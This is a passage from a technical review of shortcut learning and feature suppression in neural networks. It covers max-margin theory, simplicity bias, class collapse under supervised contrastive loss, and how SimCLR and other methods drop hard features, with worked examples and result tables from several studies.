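This is the maximum-margin solution. An invented case with the same structure shows why it can favour the shortcut. The case has 20,000 training examples with 10,000 noise values each, and the shortcut is wrong in only ten examples.

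- To use the core feature alone, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on it. The squared size of the weights is 1.
- To use the shortcut, it needs a weight of only 0.1, because the shortcut's values are ten times as large. This gives a margin of 1 wherever the shortcut is right and −1 on the ten exceptions.
- To lift the exceptions, multiply each one's noise by its label and by 0.0002, add up the ten results, and use the sum as the weights on the noise. Each exception gains about 2, because its noise overlaps fully with itself. Other examples shift by about 0.06 in random directions.
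- The squared size is now about 0.01 for the shortcut and 0.004 for the noise. Compensating for the random shifts raises the total to roughly 0.02, still far below 1.

The gain for each exception grows in proportion to the number of noise values $d$, while the side effects on other examples grow only as $\sqrt{d}$. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if there are few enough exceptions, there are enough noise values and the shortcut's values are large enough. Its accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. The result also holds when there are more examples than weights, so the problem does not require an oversized model. But the theorem shows only that suitable constants exist, without giving their values, so it is unclear whether the experiment with 1,000 examples meets its conditions.

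Puli and colleagues use this result to criticise other explanations. A preference for linear over nonlinear features can't explain their experiment, since both features are linear. This preference also describes early training and doesn't explain why a better feature fails to take over later. They add that their data violate an assumption behind part of the gradient starvation theory. As a remedy, they suggest losses that push all margins toward the same value. In their linear task, only the core feature can produce equal margins.

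Their CelebA results also show how much plain cross-entropy depends on its settings. The trained network reached 72.8% accuracy on its worst group when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but 57.5% when they chose them without knowing the groups. A reported failure of plain cross-entropy may therefore partly reflect poor tuning.

### How strongly trained networks prefer easy features

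Shah and colleagues tested nonlinear networks on lists of 50 numbers. In one position, a single threshold separated the two classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. Every position predicted the label perfectly on its own.

After training, the researchers shuffled either the simple feature or all the complex ones among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' score to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling all the complex features left it at a perfect 1.0. The same happened with a network of 2,000 hidden units and data containing one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

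The same pattern appeared in images of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where zeros were always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks classified these images perfectly, and shuffling the photographs did not change their accuracy. Yet one of the four architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The networks preferred the simple feature even when this reduced their accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test set, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Their training accuracy was 98% to 99.9%, so they had probably memorised many of the training examples that the simple feature gets wrong, as the linear classifier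 did in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

The networks learned a boundary much closer to the data than one that used all 50 features would have been. This is compatible with the claim that training maximises the margin, because gradient descent maximises a margin measured relative to the size of the weights, or within the hidden layers. Pezeshki and colleagues observe that a large margin there can accompany a small one in the input space.

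Shah and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified case, in which a network with one hidden layer is trained on data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many noise values. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, while its weights on the three-band feature have barely changed from their random starting values. The theorem describes only this early stage, so the evidence that the preference for the linear feature lasts comes from the experiments.

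Hermann and Lampinen found that they could predict which of two features a network would prefer by checking which was easier to decode before training. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on Trifeature images in which two features always coincided, so that either one was enough to predict the label. After training, linear probes decoded colour better than shape when those two coincided, and shape better than texture when those two did. Probes on the untrained networks had produced the same ranking.

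When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training AlexNet made shape harder to decode than it had been before training. When shape predicted the label perfectly but colour was only partly correlated with it, the networks learned shape. The decodability of the less reliable feature changed little as its correlation with the label rose, until the correlation became very high.

On the binary lists, the networks could prefer an easy feature to a more predictive hard one. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, but the networks already preferred the easy one when it matched in 80%. Here too, the easy feature was more decodable before training. Probing an untrained network is therefore a low-compute first check on a new dataset, but the evidence for it comes from two pairs of visual features and one pair of binary ones.

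When an easy feature is an imperfect predictor, a network may still learn the harder one, but later. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on parity features, which depend on whether the number of inputs with a given value is odd or even. Parities of more inputs are harder to learn. In one experiment, the core feature was a parity of ten inputs and the shortcut a parity of four. The networks took longer to learn the core feature when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with it, but they eventually learned it perfectly even when the two agreed 99% of the time.

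These networks saw fresh examples at every step, so they could not memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues and Shah and colleagues trained their networks repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, which probably explains much of the difference. When Qiu and colleagues also limited the data, slower learning of the core feature led to worse results on examples that contradicted the shortcut.

In one study, separate groups of units learned the core feature and the shortcut, and the shortcut stayed in the representation after the network had learned the core feature. Retraining the final layer on balanced data helped mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut units. But core and shortcut learning could overlap in time, which undermines methods that assume a network early in training has learned only the shortcut.

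Li and colleagues saw a similar sequence on coloured digits, where networks used colour first and the digit later. Adding random noise to the images made the networks rely more on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. This would make sense if the noise gave the networks more ways to memorise the exceptions.

### Class collapse under the supervised contrastive loss

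Training on labels can also remove features that do not compete with any shortcut. For example, the supervised contrastive loss pulls the representations of terriers and greyhounds together because both have the label "dog". *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier proofs that, at the loss's minimum, all training examples of a class are represented by a single point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. With $m$ classes, the cosine similarity between any two of these points is $-1/(m-1)$, or about −0.05 for 20 classes.

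This result concerns the training examples. A user of the encoder needs to know whether terriers and greyhounds also merge in new photographs. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analysed this question for a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx + b$ and inputs of the form

$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi.$$

Here $y$ is the class, $y_{\text{sub}}$ the subclass and $\rho$ an irrelevant feature such as the background. Each is +1 or −1. The vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_k$ are perpendicular directions, the numbers $\phi$ are feature strengths, and $\xi$ is noise. They used a simplified loss, the spectral contrastive loss:

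$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\right].$$

In the supervised version, $x^+$ is an example of the same class as $x$, and $x^-$ is drawn from the whole training set.

Xue and colleagues prove that some minimisers of this loss encode the subclass so well that a linear probe can predict it almost perfectly on new data. These encoders still represent all training dogs identically. They can do this by using the noise in each training photograph to cancel the difference between terriers and greyhounds. New photographs contain different noise, so the difference reappears.

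This cancellation requires extra weight, so the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest weights of all minimisers, puts none on the subclass feature. No linear probe can then distinguish the subclasses better than chance. This result assumes the subclass feature averages to zero over the dataset. Otherwise, a small weight remains, which shrinks as the number of training examples and views grows.

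Xue and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns the subclass feature early in training if that feature's average is far enough from zero. Early training mostly aligns the weights with the strongest direction in the class averages, and a subclass feature with a large average contributes to that direction. In simulations, the encoder first separated the four combinations of class and subclass, then merged the subclasses, reaching the collapsed solution. The researchers conjecture that simplicity bias causes this unlearning, but they have not proved that gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution.

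They observed the same rise and fall in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories that form 20 broader groups of five. They used the standard supervised contrastive loss with only the 20 broad labels, then tested the representation with linear probes for the 100 categories. Accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell to a low level, while accuracy on the 20 broad labels did not fall. They also reported some categories individually, such as "road" and "rocket", and the best of these reached around 80% before declining.

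In a related comparison, the supervised contrastive loss alone gave a final accuracy of 26.1% on the 100 categories. An encoder that recognised the broad group perfectly but kept no finer information would score 20%, so little of that information was still easy to extract. Adding an unsupervised contrastive term raised accuracy to 41.4%.

Lee and colleagues object that Xue and colleagues' theory applies to the spectral loss, which practitioners rarely use. The CIFAR-100 experiment partly addresses this objection, since it used the standard loss. Lee and colleagues' own theory covers the standard loss but optimises the representations directly rather than training a network to produce them, so it does not establish what happens on new images. When a model is trained with broad labels but will need finer distinctions later, it is worth probing for the subclasses during training, because accuracy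 on the training labels does not show whether the representations still distinguish them.

### How the amount of data decides which feature wins

The compression account of Marty and colleagues implies that preferring simple features can also be a reasonable response to limited data. If we add a third rule to the earlier example of the digit and the dog, the ideal learner uses the core feature over a range of dataset sizes.

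The digit rule again takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label. The dog rule still takes 61,000 bits but now wastes 0.05 bits per label, because some dogs are half hidden. A third rule also uses watermarks that identify the source of each photograph. It takes 261,000 bits and wastes none, because knowing the source helps with the unclear cases. The totals (description plus wasted bits) are as follows.

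| Training examples | Digit rule | Dog rule | Watermark rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31,000 | 66,000 | 261,000 | Digit |
| 1,000,000 | 301,000 | 111,000 | 261,000 | Dog |
| 10,000,000 | 3,001,000 | 561,000 | 261,000 | Watermark |

The learner uses the dog rule when trained on between 240,000 and 4 million examples. More data helps below that range, but above it more data hurts if the detector will run on photographs from new sources, where the watermarks are no use.

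Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, using coloured digits with a watermark in the last column of pixels. As the number of training examples grew, the networks switched from colour to shape, and then from shape to watermarks, so reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. The networks switched from colour to shape with fewer examples when colour was a less reliable guide to the label. They needed more examples to switch from shape to watermarks when there were more watermark patterns.

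This suggests collecting photographs in which the digit is wrong, because they increase the loss from relying on the shortcut and make the learner switch to the dog sooner. Photographs from many more sources may delay the switch to watermarks, since the learner has more patterns to memorise.

The account also suggests another interpretation of Hermann and Lampinen's result on the binary lists. The easy feature matches the label 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, while the hard feature matches 90% of the time and leaves 0.47. The networks trained on 256 examples, so switching to the hard feature would have saved about 65 bits. If the hard rule took more than 65 extra bits to describe, an ideal learner would have kept the easy feature, as the networks did. The formula predicts that the learner would switch to the hard feature if it had enough examples.

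The compression account has two important gaps. It compares rules that each use a separate feature, but real features interact, and each only partly predicts the label. It also includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps, and training can stop before the network reaches the rule the formula predicts.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that this second gap matters. It compares fully connected networks with Transformers in experiments on parity features. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but Transformers trained for a fixed number of steps sometimes did worse with more distinct examples. Their accuracy was low even on the training set, so the cause was slow learning, not overfitting.

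Paren then increased the number of steps in proportion to the dataset, so that the networks saw each example about 320 times on average. More data now let the Transformers learn harder features, although they still learned more slowly on features they had only partly learned. The two architectures differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of architecture. If a network fails to learn a hard feature and its training accuracy is also low, longer training may help more than additional data.

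## What contrastive training learns and what it drops

In supervised training, an easy feature crowds out a harder one only if it helps to predict the label. In contrastive training without labels, the easy feature only has to appear in both views of a picture and differ between pictures. A randomly chosen digit overlaid on each picture meets these conditions even though it is unrelated to the object.

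### How a few shared bits satisfy the loss

Suppose every picture carries a random code of $b$ bits, both views keep it, and an encoder represents only the code. For each anchor there are $B$ candidates, namely the positive and $B-1$ rivals. The encoder can rule out every rival with a different code. A rival has the same code with probability $1/2^b$, so about $(B-1)/2^b$ rivals remain on average, and the encoder can only guess between them and the positive. A guess among $k+1$ equally likely candidates costs $\log(k+1)$, so the average loss is at most

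$$\log\left(1 + \frac{B-1}{2^b}\right).$$

This idealised illustration assumes that the network reads the code perfectly and can make its similarities arbitrarily extreme. The losses below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Bits in the code | Rivals with the same code, out of 1,023 | Loss left with 1,024 candidates | Loss left with 8,192 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 | 9.01 |
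| 5 | 32 | 3.50 | 5.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 2.20 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With 1,024 candidates, a model that uses the 15-bit code reduces its loss from 6.93 nats to 0.03. Everything else in the picture, including the dog, can lower the loss only by that remaining 0.03 nats.

Doubling the number of candidates cancels only one bit. Chen and colleagues found the same limit when they trained a ResNet-18 on images containing only a random code, using only the part of the loss that pushes representations apart. The loss stopped improving after a few bits. They estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion examples, larger than most datasets.

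The calculation also suggests why the number of different handwritten digits mattered so much in the stamped photographs. Knowing only which of the ten numerals a picture carries provides 3.3 bits and leaves 4.64 nats. But MNIST's training set contains 60,000 different drawings, and an encoder that could recognise each one would have up to 15.9 bits, leaving 0.02 nats. Cropping and colour distortion make the drawings harder to recognise, so the encoder would have fewer bits in practice.

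A mark unique to each picture is the extreme case. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports that when SimCLR was trained on CIFAR-10 images with such a watermark in the top-left corner, the loss quickly dropped to zero once the network had learned the watermark. The loss fell much more slowly on the same images without it.

### What SimCLR keeps when features compete

On the stamped photographs, Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off between digits and objects when they changed the batch size or the depth of the projection head. The failure was even clearer on RandBit, where the experimenter sets the number of random bits. Adding a few bits made linear probes much worse at classifying MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels, which contain the whole picture. Results on ImageNet were similar. The reported bit counts are slightly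 too high because some pictures received the same random number by chance.

MultiDigits images pair a digit 20 pixels wide with a second digit of the same size or larger. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR at a temperature of 0.2, then used linear probes to identify digits of each size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Width of the second digit in pixels | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
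|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit, supervised training | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| First digit, SimCLR | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Second digit, SimCLR | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| First digit, untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

Accuracy fell mostly between 50 and 60 pixels and ended close to that of an untrained network. A lower temperature delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Both digits come from the same collection and are about equally useful for identifying a picture, so their difference in size determines which one the contrastive network learns. The supervised network stayed near 99%, presumably because its labels covered both digits.

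Objects in the same picture do not always suppress each other. In another experiment, all the digits were 28 pixels wide and landed at random positions, and SimCLR's accuracy was 98.9% with either one or eight digits per picture. The network did well with eight even though the shared-bits calculation alone might suggest that it would learn one digit and ignore the rest. The same stroke detectors work for every digit of that size, and random crops often remove different digits from the two views, so a network that relied on a single digit would often fail.

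Changing the form of the contrastive loss made little difference. Chen and colleagues rewrote InfoNCE as

$$L = L_{\text{alignment}} + \lambda L_{\text{distribution}},$$

where the alignment term pulls the two views of a picture together, the distribution term spreads the representations out, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They then tried other distribution terms, including one that pushes the representations towards a bell curve and one that spreads them evenly through a cube. After 800 epochs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, linear probe accuracy was between 93.2% and 94.1% for every loss and every batch size from 128 to 1,024. On RandBit, neither a different loss nor a different batch size prevented the suppression. Momentum contrast (MoCo), which keeps negatives from earlier batches in memory, did not help either.

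Preliminary tests with BYOL, a method that compares two views without using negatives, also showed suppression on RandBit. The shared-bits calculation counts negatives, so it can't fully explain the suppression. A variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing its input, showed much less suppression.

### Suppression in faces and sound

Features also compete in real photographs. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, trained encoders on FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They then froze the encoders and tested how well a classifier could recover each attribute.

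| Training | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no labels | 43.9% | 78.1% | 61.7% |
| Supervised on ethnicity only | 42.1% | 76.8% | 69.4% |
| Supervised on all three | 54.8% | 91.9% | 68.8% |

SimCLR's encoder was only slightly better for predicting age and gender than one trained on ethnicity labels alone. Li and colleagues conclude that ethnicity suppressed the other two attributes, but only partly, because how ethnicity appears in a face varies with age and gender.

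In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), Tonmoy describes a similar conflict in an audio encoder trained to match clips with their captions. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

Tonmoy tried to restore the lost ability by training on two sets of clips. Training on the larger set, 29,428 clips with captions that mentioned vocal emotion or sounds such as laughter, barely changed emotion accuracy. The smaller set contained 7,442 clips of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions. Training on it for 150 steps raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%, while keyword accuracy fell by five points.

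The captions probably explain the difference. The larger set had 25,392 different captions, and an encoder can match a clip of a man yelling near some ducks by recognising the ducks. In the smaller set, many clips contain the same sentence, so the encoder has to use the emotion to tell them apart. The actors' clips also resemble the acted speech in the emotion test, which could account for part of the gain. Tonmoy therefore kept the audio of the larger set and reduced the variety of its captions until only emotion distinguished them. Emotion accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points over three runs, and keyword accuracy fell. In that experiment at least, the encoder learned emotion because it could not match clips to captions without it.

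Training on images with sound can make one object dominant, like the large digit in MultiDigits. In *Whence the Voice?*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a contrastively trained model two video frames side by side, with their sounds mixed, and had it mark where the sound came from. Its average precision was 63.4% for the source it located better and 13.9% for the other. The researchers chose the dominant source in each test after seeing the result, which inflates the gap because even a model with no systematic preference would score better on one source than on the other.

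### Why a minimum of the loss can leave out a feature

An encoder could drop the dog because training stopped too early. But Robinson and colleagues prove that it can also drop the dog at the lowest possible loss. With infinitely many negatives, and after removing constants, InfoNCE becomes

$$L = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+} \log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau},$$

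where $f(x)$ is a representation of length 1, $x^+$ is the other view and $x^-$ is a view of a random picture. The two terms are again alignment and distribution. Proposition 1 assumes that a picture consists of several independent features, that each feature is a point spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the representation, and that no augmentation changes a feature. The proof goes as follows.

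1. Pick any feature and let the encoder output its value, ignoring the others.
2. Both views have the same value, so the alignment term is zero, its minimum.
3. The values are spread uniformly over the sphere, so the representations are too. An earlier theorem by Wang and Isola shows that this minimises the distribution term.
4. The encoder is therefore optimal, whichever feature it copies. One that copies the digit suppresses the object, and one that copies the object distinguishes it, at exactly the same loss.

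The proposition's assumptions matter because real features often have only a few values. If an encoder represents only which of ten shapes a picture shows, it can't distinguish the positive from the roughly one-tenth of negatives that show the same shape, so representing another feature would lower the loss. Each encoder in the proof also keeps just one feature, so the proposition doesn't show that a network could easily learn both.

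Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, define suppression more loosely than Robinson and colleagues do, using linear probes. For a chosen target $h_j(x)$ with an average of zero, they define the readout error as

$$e_j(f) = \inf_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_j(x) - a \cdot (f(x) - \mathbb{E}f(x))\right)^2\right],$$

where $a$ contains the weights of the probe. If the error is above zero for any target, the encoder counts as suppressing features. Nearly every real encoder would fail this test for some target, so the size of the error is more informative than the label.

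Robinson and colleagues also tested whether a lower loss makes a representation more useful. They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature with different settings and compared each one's InfoNCE loss with the errors of linear probes for colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Among seven encoders trained on photographs stamped with digits, those with a lower loss tended to have better digit recognition but worse object recognition.

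Lowering the loss may not have caused the damage, because the encoders also differed in temperature or in how strongly training favoured hard negatives, and both settings change which features a network learns. The researchers calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which probably gave encoders trained at that temperature an advantage. On these datasets, picking the encoder with the lowest loss would still tend to select one that represents the easy feature well and the hard ones poorly.

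### Too few dimensions

Proposition 1 does not determine which of the equally good encoders training will produce. Xue and colleagues address this question with the linear encoder and spectral contrastive loss from their work on class collapse. Each positive pair now consists of two views of one picture instead of two pictures from one class.

Each picture has a class, a subclass and one of $K-2$ irrelevant features. In the first theorem, the views preserve all of these and change only the noise. To represent everything, the encoder needs $K+1$ output dimensions, one for each feature and one for a constant shared by all pictures. If its actual number of output dimensions, $p$, is smaller than this, it has to leave something out.

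If we ignore the noise, the encoder at the minimum of the loss scales whatever it keeps to a mean square of 1. Each dimension then lowers the loss by 1, whichever feature it represents. But a feature with variance $v$ needs a squared weight of $1/v$ to reach that scale. The minimum-norm solution therefore keeps the $p$ features with the largest variances, where the constant counts as a feature with variance 1.

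In this example, $K = 4$ and $p = 4$. The class is dog or truck, the subclass is large or small, and each picture has either a stamped digit (3 or 8) or a coloured frame (red or blue). The encoder can represent four of the five rows below.

| What a dimension can represent | Variance | Squared weight | Kept at first? | Kept if the frame's variance is 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
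| Class | 0.64 | 1.56 | No | Yes |
| Subclass | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Digit | 0.9 | 1.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Frame | 0.9, later 0.5 | 1.11, later 2 | Yes | No |

At first, the minimum-norm solution keeps the frame and drops the class, with a total squared weight of 4.22. Keeping the class instead would give the same loss of −4 but a total squared weight of 4.67. If the variance of the frame falls to 0.5, keeping the frame would take a total of 5.11, so the solution keeps the class and drops the frame, even though nothing about the dogs has changed.

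Xue and colleagues trained a linear encoder by gradient descent and found that it no longer learned the class when the competing feature had more variance than the class. When the two variances were equal, some runs learned the class and others did not.

### Views that leave the irrelevant feature intact

With five dimensions, the encoder in this example could keep everything. A second theorem describes a case where extra dimensions do not help. It assumes so many possible irrelevant features that almost every picture has its own, as when each photograph contains a different drawing of a digit. The augmentations slightly change the class and subclass features but leave the irrelevant feature unchanged.

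The irrelevant feature now identifies each picture and is identical across its views. The class feature differs a little between the views, so including it would make their representations agree less. Xue and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution then gives the class feature no weight, no matter how many dimensions the encoder has.

Li and colleagues had seen what looks like the same problem on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, in which each picture shows a handwritten digit on a randomly chosen photograph. A supervised network trained to identify both the digit and the background object was right on 93.0% of the digits and 54.5% of the objects. With SimCLR's frozen representation, the results were 14.9% and 47.3%. A network trained only on background labels did about as badly on the digits, at 12.9%. Here the photograph dominates and the digit is lost, the reverse of what happened when Chen,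 Luo and Li stamped nine copies of a digit on each photograph. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on the dataset, including its sizes, backgrounds and augmentations.

### What a wider embedding achieves

The two theorems lead to different advice. If the encoder has too little room, a wider embedding (one with more dimensions) should help. But if the views share an irrelevant feature that is unique to each picture, only better augmentations should help.

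On RandBit images made from MNIST, Xue and colleagues found that adding random bits worsened suppression. A wider embedding reduced it, except with 15 bits. Li and colleagues also found no benefit from a wider embedding on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, where SimCLR's digit accuracy was 16.0% with 512 dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024.

The largest reported gains come from the RandBit versions of CIFAR-10, with two random bits, and CIFAR-100, with one. Xue and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and varied the number of filters in every layer, which also changes the size of the embedding.

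| Embedding dimensions | CIFAR-10, ten categories | CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | CIFAR-100, 100 categories | CIFAR-100, broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 512 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| 1,024 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

(The paper's appendix describes the two CIFAR-10 tasks the other way round, but 34.4% would be worse than guessing between animals and vehicles.)

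These gains are weak evidence about suppression, because a larger network usually learns better representations anyway. Widening only the last of the network's four blocks, from 32 to 512 dimensions, raised accuracy on the ten categories from 34.4% to 58.1%. Widening the whole network to the same embedding size raised it to 72.0%, so widening the earlier layers added about 14 points. The random codes were also very short. By the shared-bits calculation, two bits leave about 5.5 of 6.9 nats with a batch of 512 pictures, so the network still had plenty to gain from the picture itself. A clearer test would repeat the comparison without random bits and check whether width helps less.

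In Tonmoy's audio experiment, reading out 2,048 dimensions instead of 1,024 closed only 18% of the gap in emotion accuracy and slightly lowered the score of the model trained before the speech data was added. A wider embedding is worth trying, but it takes a linear probe for the missing feature to confirm that it worked.

### Loss, optimisation or choice among minimisers

Researchers disagree about why contrastive training suppresses features. Robinson and colleagues attribute suppression to the loss itself, because an encoder that suppresses a feature can still be optimal. Li and colleagues argue that it happens because training fails to reach the best solution. Xue and colleagues accept that the loss has both good and bad minimisers, and attribute suppression to the optimiser's bias towards simple ones.

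The argument for failed optimisation starts with an encoder that has too few dimensions to keep all the information, even at the lowest loss it can reach. Adding dimensions filled with zeros doesn't change the similarities or the loss. Li and colleagues prove that the gradient also remains zero, so gradient descent doesn't move and the encoder still lacks the missing information, although it now has room for it.

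Using more dimensions also lowers the contrastive loss only slightly. For representations spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the distribution term is roughly $1/(2d\tau^2)$. At a temperature of $\tau = 0.5$, going from 128 to 512 dimensions lowers it by about 0.012 nats.

This argument shows that bad stopping points exist, but not that training ends at them. They may be saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent can push a network off a saddle point. The proof that they are either saddle points or local minima also assumes that the original loss curves upwards in every direction, which can't strictly be true because rotating all the representations together leaves the loss unchanged. A network that starts with random weights in all its dimensions also doesn't begin with the extra dimensions at zero.

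Wu and colleagues distinguish suppression from dimensional collapse, a related problem in which the representations occupy only some of the available dimensions. The zero-filled encoder has both problems. But an encoder could use every dimension to tell digits apart and still suppress information about the dog, so counting the dimensions in use can't replace probing.

RandBit provides some support for the view that optimisation fails. If the random code has 12 bits and there are 1,024 candidates, an encoder that uses only the code still has a loss of about 0.2 nats, most of which it could remove by also using the picture. It is therefore close to the minimum but has not reached it. Proposition 1 describes the limiting case, in which a single feature identifies every picture. The encoder is then already optimal without the dog, so longer training can't be relied on to restore it.

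The optimiser's bias matters most when several solutions are equally good. Xue and colleagues' theorems predict which feature the encoder learns in that case, but they cover only linear encoders and the spectral loss. For deeper networks, some researchers think gradient descent tends to find solutions with low-rank representations, which vary in few directions, rather than solutions with small weights.

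More recent theory attributes much of what contrastive training drops to the views. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) model a picture as a point on a sphere whose coordinates are its hidden factors, such as pose or colour. Suppose the second view can land anywhere on the sphere but is more likely to land near the first. They prove that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, every minimiser of InfoNCE then recovers all the factors, up to a rotation or reflection of the sphere.

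This guarantee fails if some factors never change between views. An encoder that distorts the space can then reach a strictly lower loss than any encoder that preserves it. For example, it can make positives easier to pick out by exaggerating the factors both views share and shrinking the ones that vary. This helps reconcile the theory with Proposition 1, which assumes that augmentations leave every feature unchanged.

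Zaliaduonis and colleagues also derive a corrected loss that accounts for the missing variation. With this loss, an encoder that preserves the space can be optimal again, but so can other encoders. Which one training finds depends on the assumptions built into the architecture. Consistent with this, the choice of architecture mattered more in their CIFAR-10 experiments when the views were less varied. The theory assumes evenly distributed factors and an encoder that can represent any function, so it can't be used to determine how much variation is enough for real photographs.

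A practitioner can test these explanations on a particular dataset by comparing two encoders. The first starts out representing the dog well, for instance because it was trained on unstamped photographs, and is then trained on stamped ones until its loss settles. The second is trained on stamped photographs from the start. The practitioner compares their losses using the same batches and temperature, and probes both for the dog. If the first encoder still represents the dog and has a lower loss, the second was stuck at a worse solution. If the losses are equal, the loss does not separate the two solutions, and the starting point and the optimiser determined which one each encoder reached. If the first encoder stops representing the dog as its loss falls, better optimisation will not help, and the views or the loss have to change.

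## Labels, contrast and reconstruction compared

No training signal makes an encoder keep the hard feature on every dataset, and labels and contrast fail in different circumstances. Suppose two datasets each consist of half dog photographs and half truck photographs, with a stamp on every photograph. In the first dataset, the stamp is a 3 on every dog photograph and an 8 on every truck photograph. In the second, it is a random 15-bit code unrelated to the photograph's class. The table shows how much of each loss, in nats, an encoder can remove by reading only the stamp.

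| Stamp | Label loss removed | Contrastive loss removed, with 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 on dogs, an 8 on trucks | 0.69 of 0.69 | 0.69 of 6.93 |
| A random 15-bit code | 0 of 0.69 | 6.91 of 6.93 |

With the two numerals, a classifier can't reduce its loss any further by learning about dogs, but a contrastive encoder still has 90% of its loss to remove. With the random codes, learning about dogs still reduces the classifier's loss but not the contrastive encoder's.

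### When the easy feature predicts the label

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, tested datasets of the first kind. They trained one encoder with labels and three (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam) by comparing views. BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives. They also trained four autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. All eight models used the same augmentations, so differences in augmentation can't explain the results.

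The researchers froze each encoder and trained two separate final layers on it, one using the original training images, where the easy and hard features coincided, and the other using a small set of shifted images, where they did not. They then tested both layers on other shifted images.

MNIST-CIFAR joins digits to photographs, as Shah and colleagues did. In the original images, zeros are always paired with cars and ones with planes. CdSprites contains three simple shapes, each with its own colour in the original images. Every encoder represented the easy feature almost perfectly. The table shows percentage accuracy on the hard feature. The figures for the original final layer are calculated from the differences that Shi and colleagues report.

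| Hard feature | Final layer trained on | Labels | Comparing views | Autoencoders | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (MNIST-CIFAR) | Shifted images | 51.5 | 86.1 | 79.9 | 50 |
| Photograph (MNIST-CIFAR) | Original images | 50.7 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 50 |
| Shape (CdSprites) | Shifted images | 44.0 | 82.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 |
| Shape (CdSprites) | Original images | 33.3 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 |

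Training without labels preserved much more of the hard feature, but this helped only after the researchers retrained the final layer. A final layer trained on the original images relied on the easy feature, regardless of the encoder. Someone who trains an encoder without labels therefore still needs some images in which the easy feature does not predict the label.

The advantage on CdSprites also appeared only when colour and shape were perfectly correlated. With a weaker correlation, shape could be recognised perfectly from both the encoders trained with labels and those trained by comparing views. The autoencoders stayed at around 50% whatever the correlation. Methods of the same type could also differ widely. With perfectly correlated features, BYOL reached 91.1% on shape and SimSiam 69.2%.

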